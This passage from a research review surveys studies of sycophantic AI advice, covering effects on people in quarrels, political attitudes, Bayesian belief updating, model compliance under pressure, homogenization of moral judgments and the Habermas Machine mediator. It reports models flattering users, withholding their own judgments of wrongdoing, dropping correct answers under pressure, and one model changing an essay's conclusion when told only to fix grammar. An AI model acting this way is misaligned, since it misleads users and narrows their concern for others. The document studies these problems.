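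*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing models' independent assessments of a user's actions with their replies to that user. Models that had judged the actions wrong often left that judgment out of their replies. Unusual moral standards can't explain the omission, because the same models had criticized the actions when they weren't answering the user.

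Klem and Peters also tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Models were generally more sycophantic in the consumer interface than in the developer version, though DeepSeek's verdicts on two-sided quarrels were an exception. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times as high in the consumer interface. At that ratio, a model that gave developers such replies half the time would give them to ordinary users 88% of the time. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied mainly on developer versions, so the published rates may understate how often chatbots are sycophantic to people who ask about their quarrels.

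Whether newer models are less sycophantic depends on the measure. Klem and Peters cite an earlier study in which overt praise and sycophancy in ChatGPT averaged 1.66 with GPT-4o and 0.78 with GPT-5. But they report that two standard tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. One test mainly measures agreement with factual claims, and the other measures whether replies protect the user's self-image.

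### What agreement does to the people in the quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels, as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

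Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how ratings differed between the sycophantic AI group and the critical AI group.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone of the reply varied | +2.07 (62% higher) | −1.34 (28% lower) |
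| Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | +1.55 (43% higher) | −1.04 (21% lower) |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | +1.03 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about their own lives than about imagined ones. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

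A warm, humanlike tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a human instead of an AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) suggests that labels also do little to reduce the influence of sycophancy. Sycophancy had stronger effects on people who thought the adviser was objective, which is a problem if users go to AI because they expect a neutral opinion.

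The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no control group that talked to a neutral AI or to no AI. Some of the difference could therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty. That guilt was arguably deserved in the imagined quarrels, but no outsider had judged who was at fault in the real ones, and the team had deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes. A woman who had been reasonable with her sister could still have been assigned the chatbot that treated her behaviour as unacceptable. The sycophantic side of the comparison was realistic, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 affirmed users about as often as the sycophantic chatbot when the team gave them the same conversations without special instructions.

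### Who the conversation leaves out

The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often than the critical one did, according to an exploratory analysis of the live conversations in Cheng and colleagues' preprint. It raised that person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the critical chatbot did so much more often throughout the conversation. GPT-4o labelled the messages, and two experts who each checked a sample of 100 agreed with its labels about perspective 85% and 94% of the time.

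Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophancy makes people less willing to make amends partly because it leaves out the other person's perspective. Someone who spends eight turns discussing their own good intentions, without considering how the evening looked to their sister, has less reason to apologise. Their study provides the most direct evidence so far of how AI advice might narrow concern. Advice may do this just by leaving the other person out, even if it never criticises them.

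However, the instructions could have produced much of this difference, since a chatbot told to call someone's behaviour unjustified will naturally mention the person affected, while one told to defend it doesn't need to. The analysis also counted what the chatbots wrote, so it can't show whether participants thought less about the other person.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this more directly in a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people. They compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking a side. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more or take their perspective less than those who had used the neutral one. This suggests that some of the contrast in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the critical chatbot prompting people to consider the other side, which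 is encouraging. But Cheng and colleagues also report that people often read neutral replies as mild approval. If so, a neutral AI is slightly sycophantic too, and comparing against it would understate the effect of sycophancy.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one did not detectably reduce intellectual humility (d = 0.01) or lead people to rate themselves more favourably against the average person (d = 0.06). Its users were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), and by the end they were almost as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask friends and family. Friends sometimes point out how things look to the other person, so replacing them with an AI could matter, but the trial didn't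 measure concern for anyone outside the conversation.

### From quarrels to groups

The experiments tested whether people admit fault to someone they know, not whether they count the interests of prisoners, foreigners or animals. The results therefore don't show that people gave anyone less moral weight. A man who won't apologise to his sister probably still counts her among the people he cares about most, and would drive her to hospital if she needed it.

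The same mechanism could plausibly apply to groups. If a user complains about the refugee family next door and the reply only discusses how stressful this must be for the user, it leaves out the family's side, just as the sister's was left out. The family's side might be even easier to omit, since the user may never hear it from anyone else. But Cheng and colleagues' evidence on what models affirm hardly covers such cases. Of the 6,560 statements about harmful actions they used to test the models, only 19 involved hate or harassment and 4 involved extremism.

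The closest evidence on attitudes to groups comes from *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), in which a model instructed to be sycophantic produced content that other models flagged as biased. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether such content changes anyone's attitude to a group.

Studies of political opinions are somewhat more relevant to this question than studies of private quarrels. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effects. Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves more highly on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the sycophantic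 chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them as highly biased.

When opinions on an issue such as refugee policy become more extreme, some people's concern may widen while others' narrows, so the average may stay the same, as in the two-user example. Conlon and Schwardmann also report that the experiments found no effect of standard models on these attitudes. The shifts came from models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree.

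Rathje and colleagues found that presenting one-sided facts made users' views more extreme and certain, while validation mainly affected how much users enjoyed the conversation. A developer who made a chatbot less gushing without changing which facts it presented might therefore fix the less important part of the problem.

### How one-sided evidence misleads a careful thinker

People don't have to be gullible or biased for selective evidence to mislead them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this for someone who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs:

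new belief in a hypothesis ∝ old belief × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true

Suppose a player must discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, and the first example is 2-4-6. She thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two" or "any three even numbers". For illustration, say 10 sets fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one, all equally likely. She mentions the narrow rule to a chatbot, which replies with 8-10-12. That set has a probability of 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one, so her confidence in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 99%.

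Her arithmetic is correct, but she assumes that the chatbot drew its example from the true rule. It picked one to fit her guess, and would have done so whichever rule was true. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis stays where it started, so the group gets no closer to the truth even as individual users become more certain. This happens because users pick their guesses in proportion to their beliefs and the chatbot picks examples from those guesses, so the examples appear as often as the users already expected.

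In the experiment, 557 people played a version of this game with GPT-5.1 over three rounds. The true rule was that all the numbers were even. When the examples were random sets that fitted the true rule, 29.5% of players discovered it. When the model chose examples to confirm the player's guess, 8.4% did, and when the model behaved as it ordinarily does, 5.9% did. The ordinary model also raised players' confidence about as much as versions instructed to be sycophantic.

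A number game has a right answer, so these results apply most naturally to belief-based exclusion. A woman who suspects that fish feel no pain could ask a chatbot about it, receive three real arguments for her view, and reasonably become more confident if she took them for a fair sample of the arguments on both sides. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on beliefs about who can suffer. The proof doesn't apply to users who know that the chatbot is choosing its examples to please them.

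### When flattering advice brings people together

That exception may be common. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,510 US adults to make ten decisions each from a set of 30. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger, who would usually receive double the amount. Other decisions involved compensation for carbon emissions, a fund shared with other players, or the value of curing 100 people of a disease. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided straight away or talked for a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

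The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on the participant's side. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they used the chatbot than if they decided without AI. The team also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

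The more sycophantic chatbot, which was 59 points more likely to raise an argument on the participant's side, weakened this effect but still didn't push people further apart than they would have been without AI. The results for moral decisions did not differ significantly from the rest.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn to discount the flattery, much as an employee whose manager calls every draft excellent stops paying attention to the praise but can still learn from the manager's specific comments. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did. The advice was also only 62% supportive, and conversations brought people closer together when they contained more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments.

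These results conflict with Cheng and colleagues' less than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. An approving chatbot can leave people feeling more in the right than a disapproving one does, even if an ordinary chatbot slightly moderates their views. The subject probably matters too. Hardly anyone has a long-held opinion about how much of $3 to send to a stranger, but people in a family quarrel or a debate about immigration have often taken a side long before they ask a chatbot. Some of the decisions involved real money for other people, but a smaller gap between participants doesn't mean that they became more generous.

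A smaller experiment found that people's policy opinions moved little in either direction. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed a four-day working week, plastic bans and social media moderation with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a separate test, the standard version agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a version told to put accuracy first and 89.5% for the most sycophantic one. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, though with about 50 people per version the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose some confidence in their opinion, and they rated that version as less respectful and less satisfying.

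### When the user pushes back

A user who dislikes a model's moral judgment can also argue with it. Ideally, the model would change its answer when the user has a good point and keep it otherwise. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models by telling them that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving reasons. On factual questions, models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right one, and abandoned 32% of their right answers when pushed towards a wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were 37%.

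If models yield equally to pressure in either direction, a user who wants to dismiss a group's interests could get agreement as easily as one who wants them taken seriously. But the models' first answers to the moral questions matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing between two options. A model that can't identify which answer the benchmark counts as better can't selectively resist pressure toward the worse one. The result may therefore reflect a failure to understand the questions, or a problem with the benchmark, more than a particular weakness to moral pressure. The models, which included GPT-4o and several small open ones, are also old.

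Making models more stubborn wouldn't solve the problem. When Kim and Flanigan told the models to judge independently of what others thought, they resisted good and bad pressure by nearly the same amount. Such a model would resist a user who insisted that bees don't matter, but it would also resist one who correctly pointed out that its pesticide advice had left them out. Similarly, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* warns that models trained to challenge users may start to criticise people who have done nothing wrong.

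## Does AI advice make people's moral judgments more alike?

AI advice can bring people's moral judgments closer together, but nobody has shown that it is doing so across a whole population. For that to happen, models have to give different people similar advice, people have to follow it, and their judgments have to become less varied as a result. There is good evidence that models' moral reasoning is less varied than people's, and some evidence that people follow what models recommend. Hardly anyone has measured how varied people's judgments are after they get AI advice.

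Any of these steps can fail on its own. If users ignore the advice, their judgments stay as far apart as before. If the model tells each user what they already think, users with different views get different advice, which works against homogenization. And even if a chatbot draws its users' judgments together, their friends, churches and newspapers may pull them apart again.

### Do models give similar advice?

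*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments with those of people on the Reddit forum about quarrels that Cheng and colleagues also used. The team collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments from commenters, each with a reason. They then had ten models judge each dilemma as many times as people had, to compare the whole spread of verdicts, not just the most common one.

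When nearly all the commenters agreed, the models mostly gave the same verdict. When the commenters were split almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. For example, if half of the commenters approved of an action, a model might call it acceptable 84% of the time. On the most divisive questions, even the best models often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable". Pooling the verdicts of all ten models reduced the difference only to about 30 points, so asking several companies' models is a poor substitute for asking several people.

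The models' reasons drew on a narrower range of values too. The team used a program to extract the values mentioned in each reason and sorted them into 60 types, such as honesty and autonomy. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

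Russo and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the values, which measures how evenly the mentions are spread:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

where p is each value's share of the mentions. Dividing by the largest possible result gives a number from 0, when every mention is of the same value, to 1, when all the values are equally common. With four possible values, replies that split evenly between honesty and care would score 0.5. People averaged 0.57 per dilemma and models averaged 0.46. If the largest possible result is the one for all 60 values, these scores are equivalent to about ten equally common values for people and between six and seven for models.

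This difference looks small next to the gap between 81.6% and 35.2%, probably because the team calculated entropy for each dilemma separately, while the percentages pool all the dilemmas. People seem to use different values from one dilemma to the next, unlike models, which use much the same few in all of them.

Inclusivity was the value most underrepresented in the models' responses, and people mentioned it 41% more often. In quarrels among families and friends, though, inclusivity is more likely to be about who gets invited to a wedding than about which beings belong in the moral circle.

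Comparing one model with thirty strangers is fair for this purpose because many users may now consult the same model about problems they would once have taken to different friends. The model's narrower range is unsurprising, since one person answering the same question thirty times would probably vary even less. That range also depends partly on the model's instructions. When the team told models to reason from values sampled from human replies, the average difference in verdicts fell from 22 points to 8 and entropy rose to 0.52, although a user who asks only once would still get only one of those answers.

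The models in that study are now old, but Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, found an even larger difference with newer ones. They gave five leading models from different companies the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates and 61 *Boston Review* forums, then compared the models' essays with those people had written. An argument counted as unique if it did not substantially overlap with any other from the same group in the same debate.

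| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments in *New York Times* essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Essays taking a strong position in yes-or-no debates | 76.1% | 63.4% |

In one debate, about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models and two of the nine human writers argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. The other seven writers discussed religious purification, the advertising campaigns that sustain the obsession, and how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

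The human figures probably overstate how varied ordinary people's arguments are. Both publications commissioned their contributors, and an editor putting together a debate has good reason to choose people who will disagree. If five Americans had been chosen at random, three of them might well have argued for basic hygiene. Many of the questions were also more about policy than morality. But the models' figure of 3.4% is so low that a less varied group of people would almost certainly still exceed it.

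When Kim and colleagues told the models to make their essays as different as possible, the arguments became more varied, with 45% to 82% of the main ones unique, depending on the model. But a typical model still produced only about half of the arguments that people had made, and many of its new arguments matched nothing that any human writer had said. Together, the five models covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made.

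Training may make this worse. The team had six automatic evaluators compare essays with common arguments and essays with unique ones. Two were reward models of the kind developers use in training. All six tended to favor the common arguments. In comparisons of human essays, the reward models favored them in 67% and 75% of the debates. Training on such scores rewards a model for repeating common arguments. The unusual arguments aren't necessarily better, as the team points out, so some of this preference could be justified.

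Models also seem to lean the same way when values conflict. For *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), Chen, Choi and colleagues collected 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship and advice from men or women. They used GPT-4o to name the value behind each option, such as fulfilment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town, and sorted these values into four broad groups. They then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between the options, and calculated how often each model chose one group over another for every pair of groups.

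All three models chose "benevolence and connection" least often and favoured "exploration and growth" over it. This doesn't establish that AI advice nudges people away from commitments to others, because Chen and colleagues had no human choices to compare with, and the options may not have been equally good. If people mostly write to a friendship forum when a friend has treated them badly, the loyal option will often be the worse one, and a sensible person might advise against it too. Similar overall leanings also don't mean that users of different models would hear the same advice, since two models could each choose growth 60% of the time but in different dilemmas.

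Models also share a default treatment of animals, which largely follows Western custom. On digital minds, however, the models from different companies behaved very differently. If their advice differs as much, Claude users' moral judgments might become more alike while moving further from those of Gemini users.

### Do people follow the recommendation or the reasons?

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether people follow moral advice because of its arguments. In May 2023, they asked US adults whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. The advice was either for or against pushing the stranger, came with or without an argument, and was attributed to either ChatGPT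 or a "moral advisor". The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants judged that pushing was right.

| Advice | Told to push | Told not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The recommendation had a very large effect, but the team detected no effect from the argument. If anything, ChatGPT's advice had slightly more influence without the argument. These figures probably overstate the advice's influence a little, because the team excluded anyone who couldn't later identify the advisor and the advice, and those people may have paid the advice little attention.

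Krügel and colleagues think that people welcome advice because it relieves them of a horrible decision, and that they find reasons for following it afterwards. Their evidence is that people who followed ChatGPT's advice when it came with an argument rated it as more plausible than people who followed the same advice from a moral advisor (4.31 compared with 3.79, on a scale from 0 to 6), although they thought ChatGPT had less moral authority. A simpler explanation is that people who distrust chatbots may follow one only when its advice seems especially sensible, which would raise the average rating among followers without any rationalisation. Among all participants, the two ratings were closer, at 3.95 and 3.76.

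Even advice this influential doesn't necessarily make people's judgments more alike. Suppose that 30% of people would push the stranger without any advice. Two people picked at random would disagree 42% of the time. If ChatGPT told everyone to push and 70% ended up agreeing, the majority would have switched sides, but two random people would still disagree 42% of the time. If ChatGPT instead told half of its users to push and the other half not to, the population would end up divided almost equally, which is close to the most disagreement a yes-or-no question allows. ChatGPT behaved much like this in 2022, when its answer changed with the wording of the question. It later stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

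*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday moral problems, such as whether to keep a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 after finding out that you could get $300 for it online. In each of three British studies, participants marked their judgment on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

In the first study, 189 people read selfish or altruistic advice written by GPT-4o. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than the others. It made no detectable difference whether the advice supposedly came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a PhD, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

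The second study tested whether an advisor's record matters. The 490 participants answered a dilemma and then tried "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told one participant, who had asked about teammates not doing their share, to try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated its quality at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the helpful version. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever version they had used. Altruistic advice moved them less, perhaps because most had started on the altruistic side and had less room to move.

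In the third study, AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option to the 663 participants. One group got good reasons for it, and another got only the recommendation, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to make up the length. A third got absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200. The recommendation without reasons moved people 7 points towards selling online, and the good reasons did not work significantly better. The absurd reasons moved people 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this, so they advise caution about this result.

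The researchers conclude that people defer to AI advice case by case. On this account, users check that the advice contains nothing obviously wrong and, if it seems good enough, shift their judgment because the AI recommended it. They don't weigh the reasons or ask whether the AI has earned their trust. By contrast, participants given good reasons were more likely to report that the reasons had made them rethink, although their judgments had not shifted significantly more than those of participants given none.

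Good reasons plausibly make AI advice more persuasive, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Based on the published averages, advice with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for advice without reasons. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from about −1 to 7 points, so the study was too small to show whether good reasons add nothing to the advice's effect or double it.

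People may also have supplied the missing reasons themselves. A participant who read "sell the laptop for more money" could think of the obvious argument, that $300 is better than $200, and change their answer because it convinced them rather than out of deference to the chatbot. The argument for saving five people is just as obvious. A better test would use a recommendation whose reasons most people don't know, such as advice to avoid a particular method of catching fish. Following that advice without hearing why would be much stronger evidence of deference.

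In longer conversations about groups of people, the content has affected how persuasive the conversation is. When Kalla and Broockman's human canvassers left out the stories about immigrants, most of their effect disappeared. Someone who already has an opinion about immigrants may need more than a recommendation to change it, while a hint may be enough to sway someone who has just encountered the laptop problem.

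To the extent that people defer to a chatbot's advice, giving them different reasons would do little to keep their judgments varied. A chatbot could give one user an argument from loyalty and another an argument from honesty, but if it told both to sell the laptop to their uncle, both would shift toward selling. If it set out several arguments without recommending anything, they would have no recommendation to defer to.

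### Has the variety of judgments fallen?

The best evidence that AI makes anything more uniform comes from writing. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT came out. The variance in the texts' complexity fell by 21–50%. The team also tracked Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards, and complexity became less varied in all three after ChatGPT's release. For the stories and abstracts, drops in variety tended to follow months with more AI-written text. However, the abstracts had already been growing more alike before ChatGPT, and a correlation over time can't establish that AI was the cause.

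This finding is about style, and people who write in the same style can hold opposite views. Sourati and colleagues report that the models kept the core content, with 87% of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical. But this kind of measure compares whole texts, so it would probably give a high score to an essay in which only the conclusion had changed.

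AI revision sometimes changes a writer's conclusions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), three newer models revised 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The students' own revisions made small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

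The same team also asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the 27 who used it to write a large part of their essay than in the group without access. The other 28, who used the model lightly or not at all, wrote essays much like those of the group without access.

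Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned access to the model but not how much people used it. Someone with no strong feelings about money and happiness might write a neutral essay and also be glad to let a chatbot do the work. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem but would dilute any effect.

More neutral essays may not mean less variety. Suppose that without AI, 40% of essays are for, 40% are against and 20% are neutral. If the neutral share rose by 68.9%, to about 34%, and the other two fell to 33% each, the essays would be spread more evenly across the three positions, so entropy would rise. But the typical distance between two writers would shrink, because fewer of them would be on opposite sides. Views can therefore become more alike as measured by distance without becoming more alike as measured by entropy, so a study needs to report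 which measure it used.

An essay may also misrepresent its writer. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as other participants were with theirs. They may still have believed that money buys happiness while submitting an essay that took no side. Their views would then be as varied as before, but readers of the essays would think people had become more moderate.

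Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran two experiments. In the first, 811 Americans rated how much they thought the US should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to win). They then talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. Walter instructed it to persuade half of them towards 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. Walter had excluded anyone who already chose 4.

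These participants ended up 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control group (d = 0.42). The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58. About a month later, Walter sent participants a survey that looked like an unrelated study, and the effect was still there. But the vast majority of people had not changed their answer, so the average reflects larger moves by a minority.

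The control group's chatbot was supposed to be neutral, but Walter had instructed it to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions. This doesn't seem to have exaggerated the difference by pushing liberals and conservatives in the control group further apart, because the gap between them did not change.

The second experiment was about reducing the number of immigrants allowed into the US each year. Participants talked with a midpoint chatbot, talked with another participant who could earn $1 for moving them towards the middle, or read a list of arguments. The chatbot and list groups both moved significantly towards the midpoint, and no method worked significantly better than the others. But the experiment had no untreated control group, and Walter had again excluded people who started at the midpoint. Someone who starts at 1 or 7 can only move inward, so careless or random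 answers would also look like moderation.

Participants could then share $1 with someone who held the opposite view on immigration. They gave 20 to 25 cents on average, whichever method they had experienced. There was no sign that the chatbot had made them more generous to their opponents than the list had.

In Teng and colleagues' experiment on everyday wrongs, the chatbot also moved both low and high ratings towards the middle, though they did not present the experiment this way. The gap between the average low and high ratings fell from 4.3 points to 2.1 over two weeks, but part of that could be regression to the mean.

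In both experiments, researchers had decided which view people should reach. The results show that a chatbot can make judgments more alike when instructed to, but not that ordinary chatbots do. The best evidence on ordinary chatbots is still Conlon and Schwardmann's study, in which one brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, though the experiment tested only a single conversation.

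No study seems to have measured the spread of users' own moral views over time. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by randomly giving some people regular access to a chatbot for moral questions, asking them and a comparison group the same questions every few months, and reporting the spread of answers as well as the average. Until someone does, it is a reasonable prediction rather than a finding that AI advice makes moral judgments more alike across a population. Views can also converge within a discussion group that uses a model to find common ground, but this would not show what happens to people outside the group.

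### Hostile views and early ones

If judgments did converge, few people would miss some of the views that disappeared, such as the belief that a minority's suffering doesn't matter. But convergence could also eliminate the views of people who care about a group before almost anyone else does, since those views are far from the average too.

The formula from the first section shows what could happen to both. Suppose most of 100 people care moderately about a group, at 50 out of 100. Five are hostile to the group, at 5, and five care far more than the rest, at 95. Everyone then gets the same advice five times and gives it a weight of 0.3 each time.

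| | Hostile five | Other ninety | Early five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 5 | 50 | 95 | 50 |
| After advice of 50 | 42 | 50 | 58 | 50 |
| After advice of 70 | 59 | 67 | 74 | 67 |

Advice of 50 brings both the hostile people and the early five close to everyone else, and the average doesn't change. Advice of 70 is more generous than most people are, so it widens concern on average, but it still moves the early five back by 21 points. Any advice below 95 would lower their concern.

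Losing those five would affect more than five people, because others learn from them. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in colonial Pennsylvania, denounced slavery in the 1730s, when some Quakers still owned slaves, and his fellow Quakers disowned him. Decades later, Pennsylvania's Quakers banned slaveholding among their members. A chatbot trained on what most colonists wrote might have told Lay that slaveholders should treat their slaves kindly. If he had accepted this, nobody else would have heard his case against slavery.

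The same thing can happen to the argument even if the person who holds it never changes their mind. In the newspaper debates, the arguments that models missed most often were those only one human writer had made. A new argument for giving moral weight to a neglected being is likely to start with a single writer too.

In the immigration experiment, the midpoint chatbot was meant to move both someone who strongly wanted to admit fewer people and someone who strongly opposed any reduction to "in between". If answers to that question reflect concern for would-be immigrants, this would widen the first person's concern and narrow the second's. Walter chose the midpoint because it is a natural neutral reference point on the scale, but what it represents depends on the question. "In between" on whether to admit fewer immigrants is a different policy from "in between" on whether to admit any. On Ukraine,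 the midpoint was the government's policy at the time.

Convergence may not affect the narrowest and widest moral views equally. Developers can train a model to reject contempt for a group while letting it present unpopular arguments for extending moral concern to one. On a questionnaire about species, models already gave less speciesist answers than the average American adult, so on some questions their advice could favor wider concern than most users have. It would still hold back users whose concern is wider than the model's advice favors.

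## Whose interests count when AI mediates a group discussion?

An AI system that mediates a group discussion mostly considers the interests participants bring up. The best-tested system gives minorities within a group a reasonable hearing on average, and a different voting rule could guarantee them some influence. But animals and people outside the group depend on a participant to speak for them. Some researchers have used a second AI to do this, though it may not represent them accurately.

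### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people who disagree find common ground. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought political decisions should rest on public reasoning among free and equal citizens. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in a series of experiments with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Participants, usually in groups of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever talking to one another directly.

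Each person first writes a short opinion in private. A language model uses the opinions to draft a batch of group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these predictions to pick a winner. The system does this several times, and the real participants rank the winning drafts. Everyone then privately criticises the group's top choice, the system writes new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the group votes again. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

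To compare the machine with people, the team set up 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with training and a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. That margin is modest, the human mediators were amateurs, and neither side's statement went through the criticism stage. The machine's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the team adjusted for length. Separate judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but did not rate the two significantly differently on whether they included the minority's view.

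Groups were also less divided afterwards. The team measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves the score by 40 points, so this equals about one extra person joining the majority in every five discussions. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. However, in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, whether human or AI.

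To see whose opinions shaped the statements, the team used a program to place each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. If the majority's opinions sit at 0 on this line and the minority's at 100, the first statement landed at about 29, in line with the minority's average share of the group, 29%. After the criticisms, the statement moved to 36, which gave the minority more weight than its share of the group. People's own opinions still tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29–32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

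"Minority" here just means whoever was outnumbered on the question. If four people want to admit more refugees and one wants to admit none, that one person's view gets the extra weight.

The developers are cautious in a more recent paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the second model may predict some people's preferences less accurately than others', for instance if those people write in non-standard English. Their votes would in effect be recorded wrongly. The model that drafts the statements also has no special mechanism to ensure that its drafts cover the group's range of opinion.

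The researchers don't know how well the system would work with large groups, where the easiest statement to agree on may be a bland one. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. This would make the process easier to check, but it could disadvantage a scattered minority. If 100 of the residents share an unusual view and each sits at a different table, each is outnumbered nine to one. It is also unclear whether people would take part honestly if a real policy depended on the result.

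### How a majority can override a minority

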